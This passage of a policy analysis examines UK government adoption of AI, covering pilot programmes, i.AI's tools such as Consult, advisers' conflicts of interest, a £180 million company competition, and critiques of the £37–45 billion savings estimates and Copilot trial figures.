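Macon-Cooney and colleagues argue that the state needs enough control over a system for the job in hand, but does not need to own every part of it. An application that can switch between models gives the state some control over price and supply. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give it more control, because it can run them on computers in the UK and no supplier can switch them off. The state would still rely on other developers to train new models.

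### Pilots that do not spread

In August 2025 the government began the AI Exemplars, a set of departmental projects. The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) presented them as "scan, pilot, scale" in practice and promised to stop underperforming projects quickly. Ten months later, GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concluded that departments could run good pilots, but that expanding them was slow and laborious. Teams struggled to show a tool's value early on, get through procurement and find usable data. They also often did similar work without sharing it. GDS is now moving to a smaller number of large projects.

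This is a fairly candid verdict from the organisation that supported the programme, and it counts against part of Clifford's method. If every pilot meets the same obstacles, running more pilots will mostly repeat the problem. Dacombe had earlier made a similar argument about i.AI in *Can AI Adoption Succeed Without Digital Infrastructure?*, saying that no single team can overcome departmental silos and fragmented data, however good its tools are. He would fix the government's systems before building applications for them. Wani, who is much keener on i.AI, agrees that poor data can be the largest barrier to scale.

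The reply is that some of i.AI's tools have spread. By September 2026, i.AI reported that more than 120 councils were using Extract. That is an achievement for a small team, though well short of the plan to offer it to every council by spring. In mid-2026, Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* quoted a government spokesperson as saying only that the rollout was "ongoing".

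Funding hospitals to adopt diagnostic tools has led to some of the widest use of AI. The NHS's AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts, and by January 2026 AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays. Clifford had cited the fund as his example of how national tenders can spread AI. The fund's task was easier than i.AI's in one respect, because hospitals take chest X-rays in much the same way, while councils' old planning records vary widely.

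### Who gains from the advice

Several advocates of more AI expertise in government have a stake in the result. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, and Tony Blair both signed the foreword to the 2024 paper. A programme to create thousands of AI tools, most with outside help, would bring a lot of business to companies like Faculty. Faculty was also the source for two of the paper's examples of large productivity gains, at the National Crime Agency and the research company Verian.

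Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle, is a major donor to TBI. The paper names Oracle among the cloud providers the government should ask for favourable rates. Ellison also founded the Ellison Institute of Technology, which runs Laura Gilbert's current programme with TBI. Gilbert held the view that government needs more technical people long before she took that job, but she now works for an employer that promotes the same view.

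The circle of advisers is also small. Matt Clifford and Patrick Vallance both reviewed the TBI paper before publication. Clifford went on to write the Action Plan, which has the same 75 per cent pay benchmark, and Vallance now chairs the AI Taskforce. Reviewing a paper does not mean agreeing with it, but the similar recommendations in the paper and the plan are not entirely independent evidence that the ideas are good.

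Meta's $1 million for fellowships raises a different problem, because the money pays for people who work inside government. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* says the fellows will spend a year making open-source tools, for example to help councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair first. Seven of them joined i.AI in early 2026. Meta has released AI models for others to download and build on, so it could benefit if government engineers get used to building on such models. But the sum is less than a tenth of i.AI's 2024–25 budget, which limits Meta's influence, and open-source tools leave the government free to change supplier.

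Oracle and Faculty gain when the government buys AI tools, while i.AI's managers gain when it builds them. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence from people who gain from neither, but there is not much of it.

### Paying British companies to build

The government's largest recent commitment falls between building tools itself and ordinary buying. In August 2026 it launched a competition that pays British AI companies to develop technology for public-sector problems. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) set challenges in NHS productivity, more efficient computing, AI for defence and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Companies can receive some of the money upfront, which helps start-ups without large cash reserves, and they keep the intellectual property they create.

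By December the scheme had grown to £180 million, 15 times i.AI's budget for 2024–25, though that sum covers more than one year. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models for government on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Both contracts address the worry about dependence on a few foreign suppliers, but they don't yet do much to "fix public services", and the NHS challenge has no winner yet.

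The scheme follows Clifford's advice closely, but a company that owns its product can charge each new public body that wants it. Building in-house avoids that cost. For example, i.AI has made Minute open source, so any council can reuse its code. However, a company has a commercial reason to keep improving its product, which might have helped Redbox. The government will also need people who can tell whether Doubleword has halved the cost.

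## Do the claimed savings hold up?

Most large estimates of what AI could save the British state use the same kind of calculation. Analysts estimate what share of public-sector tasks AI could help with and how much time it would save on them, then multiply that time by staff costs. The result is the maximum possible saving, which they then reduce to account for how fast public bodies will adopt the tools and for the cost of software, better data and training.

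The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) is the clearest example:

1. AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector workers' tasks. TBI counted hardware as well as software, including advanced robots.
2. This would save a fifth of all their working time.
3. Some professions are already short of staff, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. TBI assumed that these 2.3 million people would work less unpaid overtime and that none would lose their jobs. Leaving them out cuts the saving to a sixth.
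4. The public-sector wage bill was £240 billion in 2022–23, and a sixth of that is about £40 billion. TBI's own figure is £41 billion a year.
5. Running costs of about £4 billion a year bring the saving down to £37 billion.

The government would get the full £37 billion a year only once every part of the public sector was using AI, which TBI thought would take two parliamentary terms even on an ambitious timetable. It expected a net saving of £15 billion over the first five years. Two months earlier, in TBI's joint paper with Faculty, Macon-Cooney and colleagues had put the five-year gain at £200 billion. That is £40 billion a year multiplied by five, which leaves no time for rollout. The annual figures in the two papers are nearly the same, so almost all of the £185 billion gap comes from whether the estimates allow time for adoption.

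Errors in the other assumptions also multiply. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which helps officials write business cases, suggests testing digital take-up of 70 and 90 per cent, and AI time savings of 15 and 30 per cent on a task. If both ranges applied to one tool, it could save from 10.5 to 27 per cent of the time staff now spend on that task.

### Asking GPT-4 about jobs

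The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) got its first two numbers by having OpenAI's GPT-4 judge how far AI could help with tasks listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations, rather than by observing people at work. It took workforce data from Britain's Labour Force Survey. According to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, TBI conceded that basing the forecast on interviews with experts would have been too hard. TBI pointed to earlier studies that had treated ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd" because it was trained on text by so many people.

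The linguist Emily Bender told 404 Media that TBI might as well have shaken a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) reported TBI's reply that "we did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and that it had built on academic papers and empirical research. TBI had also compared its estimates for management analysts and project management specialists with a study of closely related tasks.

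Bender's comparison is too harsh, since GPT-4's answers about jobs are far from random. But the crowd analogy is weak. A crowd's average can be accurate because its members' different mistakes partly cancel out, whereas one model can make the same mistake on thousands of tasks. Written job descriptions also rarely record how long a task takes in practice, or how long someone would spend checking the AI's work. A check on two office professions also provides little evidence about police officers.

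The government has since used a similar method. GDS used a language model to extract more than 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could assist with or automate each one. Real British job descriptions are a better starting point than an American database, but the scores are still a model's estimates.

AI has improved a lot since GPT-4, so TBI's estimate of what it can do may well now be too low. The later steps in the calculation are more doubtful, because they depend on what public bodies do with AI.

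### The government's £45 billion

In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* put "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at more than £45 billion a year, or 4–7 per cent of public spending, if public services were fully digitised. A minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), divides it into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from using digital checks to reduce fraud. (These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

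Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that officials reached their estimate by scaling up an internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. The £36 billion for automation was their cautious figure, and their upper figure was £72 billion. They set no date for achieving either. They could not have subtracted the full costs, because the government was still working out how much it would need to invest, according to the minister.

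Laura Gilbert, i.AI's founder, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". Gilbert expected some easy gains, then many projects that might each take 18 months to save 1 per cent. Richard Pope, who gave evidence alongside Gilbert, worried that AI had become synonymous with savings when ordinary digital services and better design could also provide them. Clark's *UK parliamentary committee warns £45B digital savings claim could undermine public sector* reported a committee's warning that overblown promises could damage the credibility of reform.

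### Time and money

If AI saves an official 20 minutes a day, the department still pays the same salary. The public may benefit from what the official does with that time, but the Treasury has no more money to spend. To make the saving cashable, the department has to employ fewer people or spend less on something else, such as contractors.

TBI acknowledged in its July paper that the government would have to shrink the public-sector workforce by about a sixth to realise the full savings. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reports TBI's figures as 1.15 million job cuts and about £24 billion in redundancy payments. The government could instead keep the staff and improve services, but then it could not spend the £37 billion elsewhere.

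Macon-Cooney and colleagues described their £40 billion a year as "productivity improvements", but the Tony Blair Institute's press release was less careful. Its headline was *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024).

In April 2025 the government said only that a "sizable proportion" of its £45 billion in claimed savings was cashable. A year later, GDS estimated that AI could bring the civil service gains of £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion, or 17 per cent, was cost reductions. The accompanying guidance treats job cuts as something for "extreme cases", such as when a chatbot allows a call centre to close.

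| Estimate | What it counts | Amount a year | Costs subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macon-Cooney and colleagues, May 2024 | AI across the public sector | £40 billion | Yes |
| Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | AI across the public sector, once fully adopted | £37 billion | Yes |
| UK government, January 2025 | Full digitisation of public services, including AI | £45 billion | No |
| UK government, April 2026 | AI in the civil service | £6.3 billion, including £1.1 billion of cost reductions | None mentioned |

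GDS's earlier estimates for health, education and the police add £23.7 billion, but more than half of that is in health, where TBI assumed many staff would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime.

The government's spending plans assume smaller savings than any of the estimates for the whole public sector. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reports that the 2025 Spending Review planned for almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, including £9 billion in the NHS. Departments can achieve these gains with or without AI.

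### Consult against human reviewers

i.AI's best evidence about its own tools comes from tests of Consult, its consultation tool. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult assigned themes to each response, then six expert reviewers shared out the responses and corrected the themes. They left 60 per cent of responses unchanged.

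The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. The formula is:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier test on a different consultation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other.

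The rate of agreement between Consult and the reviewers probably overstates Consult's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. People in a hurry tend to accept a plausible answer already on the screen. But some of the disagreements may have been the reviewers' mistakes, since only one person checked each response.

For ministers, the order of the themes usually matters more than the exact count. The corrections moved themes by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question, although in four of the six questions one theme moved by four or five places. Consult was much worse at identifying points missing from its list of themes. It applied the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times. This weakness matters because one reason to consult the public is to hear arguments that officials have not thought of.

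The reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check a response. Nobody timed the same work without Consult, so the evaluation does not show how much time the tool saved. Agreeing the list of themes beforehand was slow and demanding, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that this step would not be sustainable.

i.AI's next published test had a better benchmark. It used more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry, and two groups of human reviewers. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives Consult's F1 scores against the two groups as 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. This is good evidence that Consult can sort responses about as consistently as people do. The announcement also compares an 83 per cent agreement rate for Consult with 55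 per cent for the humans, but that is unfair to the humans, because Consult only had to agree with one of the two groups.

Consult took about two hours to sort the responses, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Their checking averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have read every one. Checking everything at the Scottish reviewers' median speed would have taken about 320 hours, so most of the time saved depends on trusting Consult with responses that no official reads. The UK government had announced in May 2025 that officials would soon stop reviewing every response to major consultations.

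Blind tests, in which people analyse the responses without seeing the AI's answers, are the best way to find out whether that trust is justified. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute have evaluated a similar tool both in blind tests and in a live pilot where reviewers could see and correct its work.

### What 200,000 hours is worth

In September 2026 the Incubator for AI stated on its home page that Consult had saved 200,000 hours of manual review, without explaining how it had calculated the figure. If a full-time official works 1,650 hours a year, 200,000 hours is about 121 staff-years. Assuming each staff-year costs £50,000, the saving is worth about £6 million.

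The government's own valuation gives a similar result. The government says Consult could eventually save 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, 200,000 hours is worth about £7 million. i.AI spent £5 million in 2024–25, so the benefits from Consult alone may have exceeded a year of the team's spending. Some of the saving may be cashable, because departments pay contractors to analyse some consultations.

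The £6 million figure neither refutes nor confirms the claimed £45 billion. It is only about 0.01 per cent of that total, but nobody expected consultations to provide much of it. Consult's success is also weak evidence of what AI can save in a hospital or a prison, because sorting text suits language models particularly well.

If every tool were worth £20 million a year, the government would need 1,800 of them to reach its £36 billion figure for automation. Some will be worth more, especially where staff process very large numbers of similar cases. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cite an automation programme at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that had saved more than 2 million hours and £54 million since 2017. Testing a figure for the whole public sector would require measuring many tools in different services, including the failures, and then checking what happened to the budgets.

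Consultations offer one check on TBI's method, because the government later made its own estimate of the savings. Macon-Cooney and colleagues estimated that AI could save up to £65.8 million a year on consultations, more than three times the government's figure. They assumed an improvement similar to that at the research company Verian, where analysts using AI reviewed 20 transcripts a day instead of three. Both figures are forecasts, but the government had tried the tool on real consultations before making its own.

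### Copilot and the 26 minutes

Microsoft's Copilot, the office assistant that helped make Redbox redundant, has had much larger trials. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey about how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from bands ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour. GDS used the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

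In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot, which is good evidence that they liked it. The survey is weak evidence that Copilot saved time, because nobody timed the work and there was no comparison group. Respondents were probably also keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2 per cent of them had never used it, while usage data suggested that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month.

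The government announced a saving equivalent to a year's work by 1,130 people. According to a note in Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, that figure applies the average saving in the survey to all 20,000 licence holders. Counting only the people who replied would give about 400.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was smaller and more careful. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent of them to volunteers, and analysed 300 diaries covering a week's work. Staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. If they threw away the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as lost. Most uses still saved a little time, with the largest gains in written work, but scheduling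 and making images took longer.

The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, but they could have missed an improvement because they interviewed only six colleagues without licences and did not measure the department's overall output. The usage data give a stronger reason to think that GDS's figure of 26 minutes saved a day is high for this department. Users averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach that figure. Staff elsewhere may have used Copilot more.

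The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a proper comparison group. DWP surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is the best of the three estimates, but the true figure could still be lower, because DWP did not assign licences at random and also relied on people's own reports.

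Nineteen minutes is about 4 per cent of a 7.5-hour day, far short of the fifth of working time in TBI's forecast. The two figures are compatible, because TBI counted specialised tools and robots as well as office assistants, and today's models are much better than those of 2024. But the trials suggest that giving everyone a chatbot will not be enough to achieve the savings TBI forecast.

Some DWP staff worried that Copilot would eventually lead to job losses. Ministers can reassure them by promising to use the time saved to improve services, but that makes it harder to turn the savings into lower spending.

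### Old systems and unfilled posts

The poor data and old IT that slow the spread of pilots also put the savings at risk. The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 that 70 per cent of the government bodies it surveyed were piloting AI or planning to. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money in public spending, asked officials how they would get past old IT systems, poor data and difficult procurement. Sarah Munby, then the most senior official at DSIT, admitted to "very serious challenges" across digital government.

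Staffing is another constraint. Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed* reported that half of digital and data roles were unfilled, and i.AI took years to approach its planned size. The UK government blames old technology for much of the £45 billion that public services are missing out on. Achieving the £45 billion therefore depends partly on fixing old systems, and AI tools cannot do most of that work by themselves.

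Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the National Audit Office to change how it judges value for money, so that departments could take more risks. The argument has some merit, because a team that fears criticism for every failed pilot will try very little. But this is a reason to tolerate failed experiments, and it does not make the savings forecasts more reliable.

Munby replied to the committee that the government was dealing with the foundations first, and that making more AI would not produce systemic change unless the government got hiring, procurement and funding right. Munby also argued that bringing the digital teams together in DSIT had largely resolved the audit office's complaint about confused accountability, and saw a benefit in having "one throat to choke". The July 2026 reorganisation removed that advantage by separating GDS, which produced the latest official savings estimates,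 from AI strategy.
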